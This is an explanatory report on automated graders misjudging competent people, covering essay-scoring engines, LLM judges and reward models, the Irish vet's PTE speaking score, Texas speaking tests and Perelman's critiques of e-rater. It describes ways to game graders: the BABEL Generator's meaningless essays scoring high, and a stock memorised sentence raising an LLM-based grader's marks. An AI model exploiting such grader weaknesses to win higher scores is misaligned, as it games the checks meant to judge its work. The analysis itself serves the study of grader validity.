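# When automated graders misjudge competent people, and what that shows about AI judges

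## How automated graders work and how their mistakes about competent people are recognised

An automated grader is software that scores or gives a verdict on a piece of work, such as an essay, a spoken answer, a mathematical proof or a chatbot's reply. Testing organisations use it mainly to cut the cost of human marking and return results sooner. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook of the US testing profession, lists tests that use automated graders, including the GRE and TOEFL exams for university admission, the Pearson Test of English, the licensing exam for American doctors and the school tests of some US states. AI developers have a similar need when they compare two language models or train a new one, because they may want verdicts on millions of answers, far more than people can read.

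All of these graders make mistakes. They can pass bad work, which is a false acceptance, or give competent work a low or failing score, which is a false rejection. False rejections are hard to notice because the score is often the only evidence of the person's skill. They can be recognised when there is evidence of competence that does not come from the grader, such as a native language, a degree or a checked proof. Such cases exist both for people who sat exams and for work that AI systems judged. Language models now do some of the marking in both settings, so errors found in one are a reason to look for the same errors in the other.

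### What each kind of grader imitates

An essay-scoring engine is a program that learns to predict the mark a person would give an essay by training on essays people have already marked. *Educational Measurement* divides the work into three steps. The program first extracts measurable features from the text, for instance by tagging each word with its part of speech. It then evaluates those features, for instance by checking whether subjects and verbs agree, and finally combines the evaluations into a score. In older designs, developers choose the features and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the human marks. Newer engines pick out their own features, and even their developers may be unable to say what affected a particular score. Both designs aim to reproduce human marking. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), which describes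 the marking of the state's school tests, says the engine learns to emulate how humans would score. Computer-scored speaking tests can work in the same way, learning from human ratings of recorded answers.

An AI judge is a large language model used to grade or compare answers. It needs no training on the particular exam. The user writes instructions, usually with a rubric (a list of criteria and of what each mark requires), and the model generates a mark. The model therefore imitates something less definite, roughly the examiners and reviewers in the text it learned from, adjusted by later training towards responses that people approve of. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, a project on marking psychology essays at three British universities, began its prompts by telling the model that it was an experienced examiner. Some versions added the full rubric or the expected spread of marks.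 The researchers then chose the best prompt for each model by comparing its marks with human marks on a fifth of the essays, so human marking still influenced the grading even though nobody had trained the models on it.

A reward model outputs a number for how good an answer is, and developers use that number to train another model. They usually build the reward model by collecting pairs of answers to the same question and asking people, or sometimes another AI system, which answer is better. Training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. In the most common formulation, the gap between the two numbers determines the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring answer. That probability is 50% when the gap is zero, about 73% when it is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Because the reward model is trained to predict choices between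 answers, its scores have no pass mark, unlike those of an exam. A false rejection here is a good answer that scores below a worse one, and it shifts the model in training away from writing the good answer.

### Why a high accuracy can hide false rejections

Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 95% of them are competent. The grader fails 2% of the competent candidates and 90% of the others.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
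|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Not competent | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The grader grades 976 out of 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 97.6%. But 19 of the 64 people it fails, or about 30%, are competent.

Even a good grader can produce the result in this example, because it comes from the base rate, the share of competent people among those who take the test. Competent candidates are so numerous here that a small error rate among them produces a large part of all the failures. If only half of the 1,000 were competent, the same grader would fail 10 competent people and 450 others, so only about 2% of the people it failed would be competent. Accuracy is also a weak standard in a group like the first one, since software that passed everybody would be 95% accurate.

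A testing company can truthfully state that its grader fails only 2% of competent candidates. Someone who has to interpret a failing score, such as an immigration officer or a school, needs to know that 30% of failing scores belong to competent candidates. Calculating either figure requires knowing who is competent, which ordinary exam data do not show. One way around this is to give the grader work whose quality is already known.

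### How developers measure agreement

Most essays are marked on a scale, so developers usually report how closely the software agrees with a human marker. The standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It adds up a penalty for every disagreement, divides the total by the penalty expected if both markers kept their overall spread of marks but assigned them at random, and subtracts the result from 1. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the formula, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two marks. On a scale from 1 to 6, a 5 in place of a 6 adds one unit of penalty, and a 1 in place of a 6 adds 25.

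Suppose a teacher gives ten essays the marks 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One engine is off by one mark on five of them: it raises a 2 and a 4, and lowers a 3, a 5 and the 6. Its penalty is 5, against 41 expected by chance, so its QWK is about 0.88. Another engine matches the teacher on nine essays, compared with the first engine's five, but gives the best essay a 1. Its penalty is 25, against 45 expected by chance, so its QWK is only 0.44.

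QWK therefore reacts strongly to a gross false rejection in a batch of ten, but it may not in a large batch. In a batch of 1,000 essays with the same spread of scores, 100 would deserve a 6. If an engine gave 19 of those 100 a 1, the lowest mark, and matched the teacher on every other essay, its QWK would still be 0.89. That counts as almost perfect agreement under the conventional bands used in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), where the threshold is 0.80. *Beyond Holistic Scores* also warns that QWK is sensitive to the distribution of scores and that its fixed penalty may not match what the rubric treats as serious.

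### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same work the same mark each time. It is valid if the mark means what its users take it to mean, which is a harder requirement. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score and act on it, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

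AI judges can mark very consistently and still misjudge good work. The OPRAISE team had three language models mark 100 essays repeatedly over five days. Gemini 3 Flash gave exactly the same mark 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Yet the models gave the strongest essays lower marks, on average, than human examiners had, and they agreed with one another more closely than with the examiners. Running the software again is therefore a poor way to check a disputed score, because a consistent grader will repeat its error and a second AI judge may well share it.

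Messick named two major threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct, which is the testing profession's word for the skill or quality a test is meant to measure. For example, a speaking test that scored pronunciation and pace but ignored whether the speaker could explain anything would undervalue people who are good at explaining.

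The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the skill being tested affects the score. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, so poor readers who know the subject get what Messick calls "invalidly low" scores. The error can also raise scores, as when some candidates already know the passage used in a reading test. Zheng and De Jong (2011), in *Establishing Construct and Concurrent Validity of Pearson Test of English Academic*, list background knowledge, personality and test-taking strategies among the influences that their company's English test has to keep out.

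Researchers can look for this second fault by changing something irrelevant in an answer and scoring it again. Walsh and Ivan (2026) did this in *Measuring What Matters* with 545 short answers to a test of personal and professional skills, such as teamwork. They work for the company that built the grader, in which a language model assesses features of each answer and a regression turns those assessments into a score from 1 to 5. Pasting a second copy of the answer below the first lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. In an earlier neural engine that did not use a large language model, duplicating answers had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. But adding one stock sentence that anyone can memorise, about approaching the situation in a respectful and non-judgmental way, raised the new grader's average slightly, from 3.11 to 3.28.

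The same study shows why people argue over what counts as irrelevant. Random changes to 30% of the characters lowered the average only slightly, to 2.98. Walsh and Ivan count this as a success because their test is not about spelling, but it would be a defect in a test of written English. Messick called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky and contentious". It comes up whenever a grader marks somebody down for an accent or an unusual style, because those who run the grader can reply that the feature is part of the skill.

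### When the grader and a human marker disagree

Human markers get tired, misread and differ in their standards, and two trained markers often give the same essay different marks. A difference between the software's mark and a human's is therefore not always the software's error.

Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each human mark as a true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that the essay would get from the whole population of markers. Reliability is then the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores rather than error. Even a grader that always gave the true score would correlate with the recorded human marks only as highly as the square root of their reliability, and its QWK would have about the same limit.

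Uto estimated that limit for two public collections of essays, each with two human marks per essay. In ASAP, a set of student essays in English, the two markers agreed at an average QWK of 0.75, and a perfect grader would reach about 0.93 against their combined mark. In ELLIPSE, a set of essays by learners of English, the markers agreed at 0.50, and a perfect grader would reach 0.82. Even a perfect grader would therefore appear to make a fair number of mistakes on the learners' essays, because of errors in the human marks.

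These figures support the case for automated scoring. The best engine that Uto lists for ELLIPSE reached an average of 0.69, well above the agreement between the two humans, although its developers split the data differently, so the comparison is not strict. Such an engine probably predicts the markers' average better than one more marker would. But the average itself may be wrong. The model assumes that markers' errors are independent and cancel out, and Uto acknowledges that shared biases break this assumption. If most markers undervalue an unconventional but excellent essay, its "true" score in this sense is low, and an engine that marks it down counts as correct.

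*Educational Measurement* treats agreement with human marks as one piece of evidence among several. It also raises the question of whether the markers took shortcuts, such as avoiding the ends of the scale or rewarding length, and whether they coped with answers that do not fit the rubric but clearly show high competence. An engine trained on marks with these faults will tend to reproduce them.

The same limit applies to a grader's confidence, which is its estimate of the chance that its score is right. In the Texas school tests, for example, "right" means matching the score a human would assign, so the engine can assign high confidence to a mark that is unfair to the student. Confidence is also separate from the exam's overall margin of error, which candidates cannot see if they receive only a single number. The US testing standards call for that margin to accompany every score that people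 are to interpret, according to a report to Ofqual (2010), England's exams regulator.

### Which proof of competence is strongest

Showing that a grader is at fault requires evidence from outside the grading. That evidence is stronger when it concerns the same piece of work the grader scored and when it relies less on opinion.

The strongest evidence that a grader has made a mistake is a check of the work itself that leaves almost no room for judgement. If proof-checking software accepts a mathematical proof, or an answer satisfies the equation when substituted back into it, a grader that marks the work incorrect is wrong. Such checks are rarely available for essays or speech. They also cover only correctness, so a valid proof can still lose marks for being unreadable.

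The next standard is a verdict on which several experts agree, after each has judged the same work separately and without time pressure. *Educational Measurement* ranks this above a single routine mark as a standard for judging software. The verdict is still opinion, and experts can share a prejudice, but one careless reader no longer decides the result.

A native language or long professional practice is weaker evidence than that, because it concerns the person rather than the answer. It is still very good evidence when the test claims to measure exactly that ability. If a computer-scored speaking test fails a native speaker of English, it is hard to argue that the speaker lacks English, though the recording may have been faint or the speaker may have misunderstood the task. Being a native speaker is much weaker evidence that someone's essay was misjudged, since plenty of native speakers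 write badly.

Degrees, licences and results from other exams are weaker evidence still. They may be years old, they often cover a broader or different skill, and they also depend on somebody's grading. Zheng and De Jong repeat an old caution that comparing one test with another means little unless the other test is itself valid and measures the same thing.

A single second reading by another marker is the weakest of these kinds of evidence. It is often enough to correct a score, and in most appeals it is all a candidate can get. But the second mark has its own error, and the second marker may have learned the same rubric from the same sample answers as the first marker or the engine. A second reading is most useful alongside a different kind of evidence. For example, if a native speaker fails a speaking test and independent listeners then find the recording clear and fluent, a faint microphone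 or a misunderstood task can no longer explain the result.

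## A native English speaker marked down by a computer-scored speaking test

In August 2017 newspapers reported that Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet, had scored too low in spoken English to get the Australian visa she wanted. Kennedy, from County Wicklow, had two degrees taken in English and had worked as a horse vet in Queensland for two years. To apply for permanent residency she took the Pearson Test of English Academic (PTE), which the education company Pearson runs on computers. Listening, reading, speaking and writing are each scored from 10 to 90. Kennedy needed 79 for speaking but scored 74, with 90 in the other three parts, according to BBC's *Irish vet's English fails Australian computer visa test*. Rappler's *Oral computer test deems native English speaker not fluent enough* quotes an interview in which she called the test "the one exam in my life that I wasn't nervous about".

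The immigration department accepted tests from five providers. Only Pearson used voice-recognition software to score speech, as The Irish Times' *Irish vet fails oral English test for Australian visa* pointed out.

### What the numbers 60, 65 and 79 meant

Pearson sets no pass mark for the test, although many reports said that Kennedy had failed it. The Australian government set the thresholds and used PTE scores in a points system. Kennedy's visa required 60 points, which applicants earned for age, work experience and English, among other things. She had 45 before any points for English, according to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*. The points for English depended on which category an applicant reached, and each category required a minimum score in all four skills. Pearson's *New DHA visa requirements for PTE Academic* lists the minimum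 scores before and after a change in August 2025.

| Category | Visa points in 2017 | Speaking score needed before 7 August 2025 | Speaking score needed since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0 | 50 | 54 |
| Proficient | 10 | 65 | 76 |
| Superior | 20 | 79 | 88 |

Kennedy scored 74 on the PTE, which put her in the Proficient category and brought her to 55 visa points, five fewer than she needed for the visa. A score of 79 would have put her in the Superior category and brought her to 65.

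Sasha Hampson, Pearson's head of English for Asia Pacific, said in The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* that the government required only 65, not 79. A score of 65 was the threshold for Proficient, which was not enough for Kennedy. The immigration department replied that she had not needed to take the test, because it already counted Irish nationals as having Competent English. This was also correct, but relying on her nationality would have left her on 45 points. The department added that she could ask Pearson to review her score or take another company's test. It also told The New Daily that it had no part in running the tests and knew of no other complaints about voice recognition.

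Pearson offered Kennedy a free second attempt five weeks later. She feared her visa would run out before the department could process a new application, so she applied as the wife of an Australian instead, which cost A$7,000 rather than A$3,670.

Within days a second woman came forward. She was an Australian citizen, born in Singapore, who was studying in Melbourne to become a nurse. She had a degree in English and had read the news on Singapore radio. She scored 90 for listening and writing but only 62 for speaking. The New Daily reported that this was eight points below the nursing regulator's minimum, which implies a minimum of 70. It was also too low for even the Proficient category for a visa. She asked for a review.

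### How the software scores speech

Like an essay-scoring engine, Pearson's speech software learns to predict human marks. According to Pearson (2019), the company collected nearly 400,000 spoken answers from more than 10,000 people in a field test, and human raters scored the answers for traits such as content, vocabulary, pronunciation and fluency. Pearson used these ratings to build the statistical models that score new recordings.

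The software recognises the candidate's words and locates the individual sounds, syllables and phrases. It then takes hundreds of measurements, including pace, rhythm, loudness, emphasis and accuracy of pronunciation, and models turn these into a score for each trait. An early error can carry through to the scores. For example, if the software takes one word for another, it may compare the candidate's vowels with those of a word the candidate never said.

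Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* sets out a fixed order for scoring each answer in the 2025 version of the test. In Describe Image, the candidate talks about a picture or graph, and the answer is scored first for content, from 0 to 6. An answer that scores 0 for content gets nothing for the whole task, however well the candidate spoke. Any other answer is also scored for pronunciation and oral fluency, each from 0 to 5. In Read Aloud, where the candidate reads a text from the screen, content is scored by counting the words left out, added or replaced.

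The Describe Image task makes up about 31% of the speaking score and Read Aloud about 9%, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*. Pearson also adjusts for question difficulty before converting the result to the 10–90 scale.

Pearson reports a very high correlation, 0.96, between the software's scores and human scores for speaking as a whole, but this still leaves room for errors as large as the 5 points by which Kennedy fell short. With this correlation, human scores scatter around the values predicted from the software's scores with a standard deviation 0.28 times that of the human scores (the square root of 1 − 0.96²). If we assume that speaking scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the scatter is about 4 points. The correlation also covers all speakers together. Pearson claims in its paper that the software handles more than 126 accents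 equally well, but gives no separate results for any accent or for native speakers.

### Where a fluent speaker could lose marks

Pearson never published a cause for Kennedy's score, though Kennedy said the company had offered the free retake because of "possible interference" from construction work outside the test centre. The explanations below are inferences from the scoring method and other candidates' experience. They rely on scoring criteria from 2025, which may differ from those of 2017.

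An unfamiliar accent could cause the software to misrecognise words, and in Read Aloud each misrecognised word would count as the candidate's mistake. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of a different scoring system, warns that speech recognition times words less accurately in the most heavily accented speech, and that this may affect speakers of some languages more than others. The speakers in the study were Asian learners of English, so it supports the mechanism but is not evidence about Irish accents. Pearson says in *How does PTE Academic mark different accents?* that the software looks for clear and intelligible speech, not a particular accent.

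Pauses are a more likely problem, because the published criteria penalise them whoever does the marking. The top mark for oral fluency allows no hesitations, repetitions or false starts, and the next mark down allows at most one hesitation. If a marker applied the criteria literally, someone who hesitated twice while working out what a graph shows would get at most 3 out of 5. Educated native speakers often hesitate like this. Clive Liebmann, who prepares people for English tests, complained in SBS's *Manipulation concerns over English exam* that many students who speak naturally could score low, while "confidently-spoken gibberish" with some vocabulary from the topic could score high. Hampson denied that candidates could game the test this way.

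The tasks and the room are also unfamiliar to a first-time candidate, who has to describe a graph to a computer, against the clock, while other people talk at theirs. A Canadian employee of E2Language, which sells PTE preparation courses, described how this affected her in the company's *How a Native English Speaker Failed the PTE Speaking Test*. She got top scores in the other three skills and 43 for speaking. She had whispered to avoid disturbing the others, ignored background noise when she checked her microphone, and spent the preparation time looking out of the window. She later attributed the result to loud breathing and to the bursts of air that p and b sounds send into a microphone. In E2Language's *4 Mistakes Everyone Makes on the PTE Speaking Tasks*, she concluded that the score did not truly represent her speaking.

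In E2Language's *How I got a PTE 90 (The Second Time Around!)*, she describes retaking the test and getting a 90. Her English can hardly have improved much, so the 43 was almost certainly a false rejection. But she partly credits the 90 to knowing the format and using the right methods, so the microphone may not explain the whole difference. Her employer also benefits commercially if people believe native speakers need to prepare.

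### Pearson's defence

Pearson said there was nothing wrong with its system. Hampson told The New Daily that 74 was well within the range for a native speaker. In SBS's *PTE company* she declined to discuss individual cases but argued that the test measured particular skills, that "nobody has perfect mastery of the English language", and that native speakers should not automatically expect a perfect score. She added that candidates could be nervous on the day. She also said that Pearson had developed the scoring with recordings of people who included native speakers and speakers of regional dialects, and that anyone unhappy with a score could ask for a rescore or appeal.

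She also defended software scoring in general. A human examiner may be tired or react to a candidate's appearance or personality, whereas the software applies the same standard in Beijing as in Delhi. This consistency is an advantage, but it makes the scores more reliable, not necessarily more valid.

Another part of the defence is that fluent speakers arrive unprepared. Alistair Van Moere, an adviser to Pearson, says in Pearson's *Why fluent English speakers don't always get a perfect score* that people who learned English recently often outscore people who have spoken it for a long time, and that this happens in all high-stakes tests. The article's example is a fluent speaker who may not have written an essay for years, but Kennedy got full marks for writing. Lack of practice could explain her result only if it affected just the speaking tasks. That is possible, since she had probably written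 many essays at university but described few graphs into a microphone.

Pearson had argued in its defence that native speakers vary a great deal, citing research by Glenn Fulcher, a professor of language testing, among others. Fulcher rejected this defence in *Language Testing Review of the Year 2017*. He replied that this was "precisely the point", because speech varies with the speaker, the purpose and the situation, so speed and length of pauses mean little until somebody interprets them. A speaker may pause for a long time because they lack the word or because they are choosing it carefully. Fulcher also thought the research linking such features to real-world ability was flawed. Pearson replied in its 2019 paper that a test should first measure quick and effortless processing of language, because all the other skills of conversation depend on it. Even if Pearson is right about learners,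 slow speech is weaker evidence of poor processing in someone who has used the language since childhood.

### A wrong score or a high cut-off

Kennedy's result has two main explanations. The score may have been too low for the English she spoke that day, because of noise, her accent or some other fault in the measurement. Or the score may have been fair, and the government had set a cut-off that many native speakers miss.

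A gap of 16 points between speaking and all her other scores is odd in a native speaker, which suggests a measurement fault. The conversion table in Pearson's 2025 guide equates her 74 for speaking with 6.5 out of 9 on IELTS, a rival test in which people assess the speaking. That would be a surprisingly low mark for an Irish professional, which also suggests a fault. The comparison is rough, because the table is for a later version of the test and Pearson warns that such conversions contain error.

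Kennedy's listening score of 90 is harder to interpret. Some spoken answers, such as repeating a sentence or retelling a lecture, count towards listening as well as speaking, so the score should have been lower if the software had failed to recognise much of what she said. But the Canadian woman also got a top listening score despite her problems with the microphone, so a high score does not rule out a fault.

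The evidence that the cut-off is high comes mainly from Pearson. If 74 is well within the native range, a threshold of 79 excludes some native speakers even when the software works perfectly. Hampson's defence of the score therefore weakens the case for using it this way, because people with a normal command of their own language would fall short of "Superior English". Pearson says the government sets the thresholds independently, but bases them on research data that Pearson supplies. The 2019 paper describes the PTE as a test for non-native speakers who want to study in English, whereas here it was used to rank an Irish vet for a visa. Hampson gave no figures for the native range, and checking her claim would require scores from native speakers as a group.

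Independent listeners could have settled the matter by rating Kennedy's recordings without knowing her score. A rating near 74 would have suggested that the cut-off was the problem, while one in the high 80s would have suggested a fault in the software or the recording. Nobody published such a check. From what is known, the cut-off is the simpler explanation for Kennedy, because when the pass mark falls within the range of native speakers' scores, an ordinary error of a few points is enough to fail one of them wrongly. The cut-off cannot easily explain the newsreader's 62 or the Canadian's 43. Those scores are so low that something probably went wrong with the measurement or with how the speakers approached the tasks.

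### What has changed since 2017

People now mark part of the speaking test. By 2024 a person already checked the content of every answer in Describe Image and Retell Lecture, according to Pearson's *PTE Academic Test Taker Score Guide* (2024). In August 2025 Pearson added two speaking tasks, responding to an everyday situation and summarizing a group discussion, and applied the same check to both. If the person and the software disagree about content, a second person decides. These four tasks make up roughly three quarters of the speaking score.

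The check might not have helped Kennedy, because it does not cover how a candidate sounds. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* promises that a human marker will never score pronunciation or fluency, and presents this as protection against prejudice about accents. According to Pearson (2025), the new scoring model is meant to better detect copied or unoriginal answers, so its main target is false acceptances. However, under the current guide, people score answers that are too quiet or unclear for the software, which could catch some faulty recordings.

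If a candidate pays for a rescore, human markers judge the whole performance. Two people independently mark each longer answer, and a third decides the mark if they differ. The new result replaces the old one even if it is lower, and Pearson gives no reasons for any change. Candidates can instead ask for a technical review of the audio. If it finds a problem, they get their money back, but the score stays the same.

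The Australian thresholds have also changed. Since August 2025, Superior English has required 88 for speaking, two points below the maximum, but only 69 for listening and 70 for reading. The Department of Home Affairs' *Superior English* states that the test and its scores differ from the earlier version, so a 74 from 2017 has no exact equivalent today. The new speaking threshold matches Pearson's conversion table, which equates 88 with 8 on IELTS and the old threshold of 79 with only 7. By that comparison, the software is not generally harsher than human examiners on strong speakers. Pearson says that almost 90% of the 1,522 people in its comparison study would stay in the same category or move up under the new rules.

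Candidates have mixed feelings about automated scoring. In *Test Taker Perspectives*, Barrow reports a Pearson survey of 663 people who had taken a trial version of the new test in early 2024. 77% agreed that tests marked by AI are fair, reliable and trustworthy, and 81% thought AI scoring more objective than human scoring. Many of the 20 people Barrow also interviewed wanted some human involvement, and some wanted it particularly for speaking. One thought a person would cope better with accents, while another felt calmer because no person was judging. The trial results did not count towards any visa or university place, so these people had nothing to lose from a wrong score.

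### Low speaking scores in Texas schools

Disputes over automated speech scoring have since involved far more people. Each year Texas tests about a million students who are learning English, and their speaking scores help decide whether the state still classes them as English learners. Until 2018, teachers rated students' speaking from conversations or observation during the year. Students now talk into a microphone, and software scores most of the recordings. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) found that about half of students in grades 4 to 12 got the top speaking score in the four years before the change, and about 10% a year afterwards.

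The software is not the only possible cause, because the state changed the tasks and the setting at the same time. Teachers may also have rated their own students generously. The Texas Education Agency said such shifts are not uncommon when a state starts to evaluate performance in a standardised way. It also pointed out that people train and monitor the system and score the answers it cannot handle.

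Educators described students who were fluent in class but could not get the top score. Edith Treviño, a consultant who used to work at one of the agency's regional centres, blamed the format as well as the software. Top marks required answers of 45 to 90 seconds in academic language, but she thought the prompts were often too simple to call for long answers. She also worried that the software penalised accents.

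When people rescored the recordings that schools had challenged, 9% of the scores went up in 2023 and 13% in 2022. Schools challenged fewer than 1% of all results, partly because each unsuccessful request cost them $50. Several educators said they couldn't listen to their students' answers, which made it hard to know which scores to challenge. The agency promised that starting in the 2024–25 school year, the recordings would be easier to access.

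## Essay-scoring software tested on expert prose and on nonsense

Essay-scoring engines are easier to check than Louise Kennedy's speaking score, which outsiders could not check without independent ratings of her recordings. Anyone with access to an engine can submit a text that readers already agree is excellent, or one that is obviously worthless, and see what score it gets. Les Perelman, who directed the student writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did both in the 2010s. His main target was e-rater, the engine of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams.

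### How features become a score

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring engine in the 1960s, accepted that a computer could not directly measure a quality such as good word choice. It could measure something that tends to go with that quality, such as the share of words not on a list of common words. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, calls these measures proxies and argues that later engines still relied on them.

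E-rater had more than 50 language features, grouped into 11 broader ones, according to Lim and Kahng's *Review of Criterion®*, which assesses ETS's classroom version of the engine. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) list the features used for scoring, including errors in grammar, usage and mechanics, the essay's organisation and development, sentence variety, and the rarity and length of its words. Linear regression sets the weights. Some of these features were simpler than their names imply. For example, Perelman says that e-rater measured organisation and development by counting the parts of an essay and taking their average length.

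A toy version with three features and invented weights shows how this can go wrong:

score = 1 + 0.4 × (hundreds of words) + (average letters per word − 4) − 0.25 × (flagged errors per hundred words)

Suppose one candidate writes a short, plain and excellent essay and another writes a long, ornate and mediocre one. The excellent essay gets slightly more flags because its author often begins sentences with "but".

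| | Short, plain essay | Long, ornate essay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 300 words: +1.2 | 700 words: +2.8 |
| Average word | 4.2 letters: +0.2 | 5.4 letters: +1.4 |
| Flags per hundred words | 2: −0.5 | 1: −0.25 |
| Score | 1.9 | 4.95 |

On a scale from 1 to 6, the excellent essay gets a 2 and the mediocre one a 5. Removing every flag would raise the excellent essay's score only to 2.4. Its author would have to write more, or use longer words, to score much higher.

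Scoring software can favor long essays even if no developer believes that longer essays are better. Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked for ETS, write that people who write well under time pressure also tend to write more, and that scoring models often reflect this pattern. The models' weights can therefore suit most students and still be badly wrong for someone who chooses to be brief.

### Expert prose

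In *Grammar Checkers Do Not Work*, Perelman (2016) tested two grammar checkers on "The Responsibility of Intellectuals", a 1967 essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky. WriteCheck, an online service that used e-rater's grammar-checking modules, flagged 62 problems in a 5,000-word excerpt, the longest it accepted. These included 15 supposed mistakes with articles (*a* and *the*), 14 sentences that began with a conjunction, 9 missing commas and 8 uses of the passive voice. Perelman thought only one of the 62, a sentence fragment used for emphasis, could possibly be an error. WhiteSmoke, another company's grammar checker, reported 32 grammar errors, 32 style problems and 3 misspellings in 10,000 characters of the essay.

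These are counts of flags, and Perelman reports no overall score for Chomsky. The WriteCheck result is 1.2 flags per hundred words, which would lower a score by about 0.3 of a point in the toy formula. Perelman alone judged which flags were wrong, and about a third of them, those for conjunctions and passives, look more like style advice than claims of error. Even so, 15 false alarms about a famous linguist's use of articles are hard to defend.

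Part of the reason is the base rate of errors, which is lower in expert prose. ETS reported in published research that its checker for article errors ("a," "an" and "the") had a precision of about 90%, meaning that human annotators agreed with nine in ten of its flags. Suppose that in a thousand words by a learner of English it flags nine real errors and one correct phrase. If it flags correct phrases at the same rate in a thousand words by an expert who makes no such errors, its only flag will be wrong. Precision measured on learners is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will treat experts. The 90% figure may not hold for all learners either. Perelman cites a study of 42 essays by English learners in which ETS's classroom program marked 76 missing or extra articles, and 31 of those marks were false alarms or misidentified errors.

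Fewer tests of good writing produced an overall score. Wyoming Public Media's *Computers Grade Essays Fast ... But Not Always Well* (2012) reports one by Mark Shermis, then dean of education at the University of Akron and an advocate of the technology. Shermis ran Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through an early engine meant for first-year college students, and it got 2s and 3s out of 6. "We were actually very shocked," Shermis said. A history professor said the speech is famous more for its context than its words. The speech is 271 words long and does not answer an exam question, so a human marker following a college rubric might not have given it a 6 either.

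Perelman tested e-rater on essays of his own. According to KENW's *Can A Computer Grade Essays As Well As A Human?* (2012), e-rater gave a 5 to a well-argued essay of 567 words and a 6 to one of 716 words that was padded with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences. It wrongly ranked the padded essay higher, though a 5 is still a high mark.

There is therefore little evidence that e-rater gave expert prose low overall scores, and an earlier experiment suggests otherwise. According to Cahill and colleagues, researchers in 2001 asked experts on writing and language technology, among others, to write essays that e-rater would score too high or too low. The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high, and fairly hard to get one that was too low, at least with that early version.

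### Nonsense with high marks

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces an essay that looks grammatical but has no meaning. They wrote it in four weeks, meeting once a week. One of its sentences includes the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Perelman says the essays got high scores from all four scoring engines the group could access, including e-rater.

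The most detailed results come from Score It Now, a website where people paid ETS to score practice essays for the GRE. The GRE then had two writing tasks, one to argue a position on an issue and the other to analyze someone else's argument. Perelman submitted 19 pairs of BABEL essays, 38 in all. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. Fourteen of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, close to the site's limit of 1,000. He reached that length by mixing the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords, which apparently didn't lower the scores.

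Cahill and colleagues at ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions and scored them with the 2014 version of e-rater. Most got a 4 or a 5, and e-rater flagged none of them as suspicious. A 2016 version, with new features for coherence and grammar, lowered many of the scores to 3 but left those for one of the English-proficiency tasks unchanged. The researchers say the scores were still much higher than the essays deserved.

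These are all false acceptances, but they also help explain false rejections. If a meaningless essay can get a 6, the software cannot be awarding 6s for the quality of the argument. A writer with a brilliant argument therefore gets no direct credit for it, and it can't make up for a short essay or a lack of rare words.

The vocabulary feature may have mattered less than BABEL suggests. In another ETS experiment that Cahill and colleagues describe, researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80–90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. His objection is fair if the test is meant to measure the effect of heavy coaching, but the result still suggests that a plain writer would not lose many points for using a few simple words.

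### The 2012 comparison with human markers

Shermis and Ben Hamner presented the best-known evidence for these engines in 2012. Their study used 22,029 pieces of writing by school students in six US states, divided into eight sets, and tested engines from nine developers on 4,343 of them. They concluded that the engines could produce scores similar to human ones. The public part of the collection became ASAP, the essay set that Uto later used to estimate how well a perfect grader could do. Shermis was more cautious in an interview with Wyoming Public Media. He said that the technology would not identify "the next great American novelist", and that the engines had matched human marks up to 85% of the time on shorter assignments but had done less well on longer ones.

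Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the data do not support Shermis and Hamner's conclusion. Four of the eight sets were answers about a reading passage, which markers had scored for understanding, not writing. In five sets the average answer was under 175 words. The organisers had also removed all paragraph breaks, so no engine could use them to judge an essay's organisation.

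His main statistical objection is that the study held people and software to different standards. It compared the human markers with each other, but the engines with the final mark. In the four reading sets, the final mark was the higher of the two human marks. If an essay's true worth is 3.4, two markers might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and in three of these four cases the final mark is 4. An engine trained on final marks can learn to round up, while the human markers were only trying to give the right mark. In one set, the two markers' averages were 2.31 and 2.35, the average final mark was 2.51, and the engines' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

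In the other sets, Perelman finds that human markers did clearly better than the engines on exact agreement and two related measures, but results were mixed on quadratic weighted kappa and correlation. His criticism refutes the claim that software had matched or beaten expert markers in general, though the engines were still fairly close to them. Neither side's figures show how the engines would score an expert's writing, because all the writers were school students. An engine could also get a high kappa while badly underrating a few essays, as in the earlier example.

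### ETS's replies

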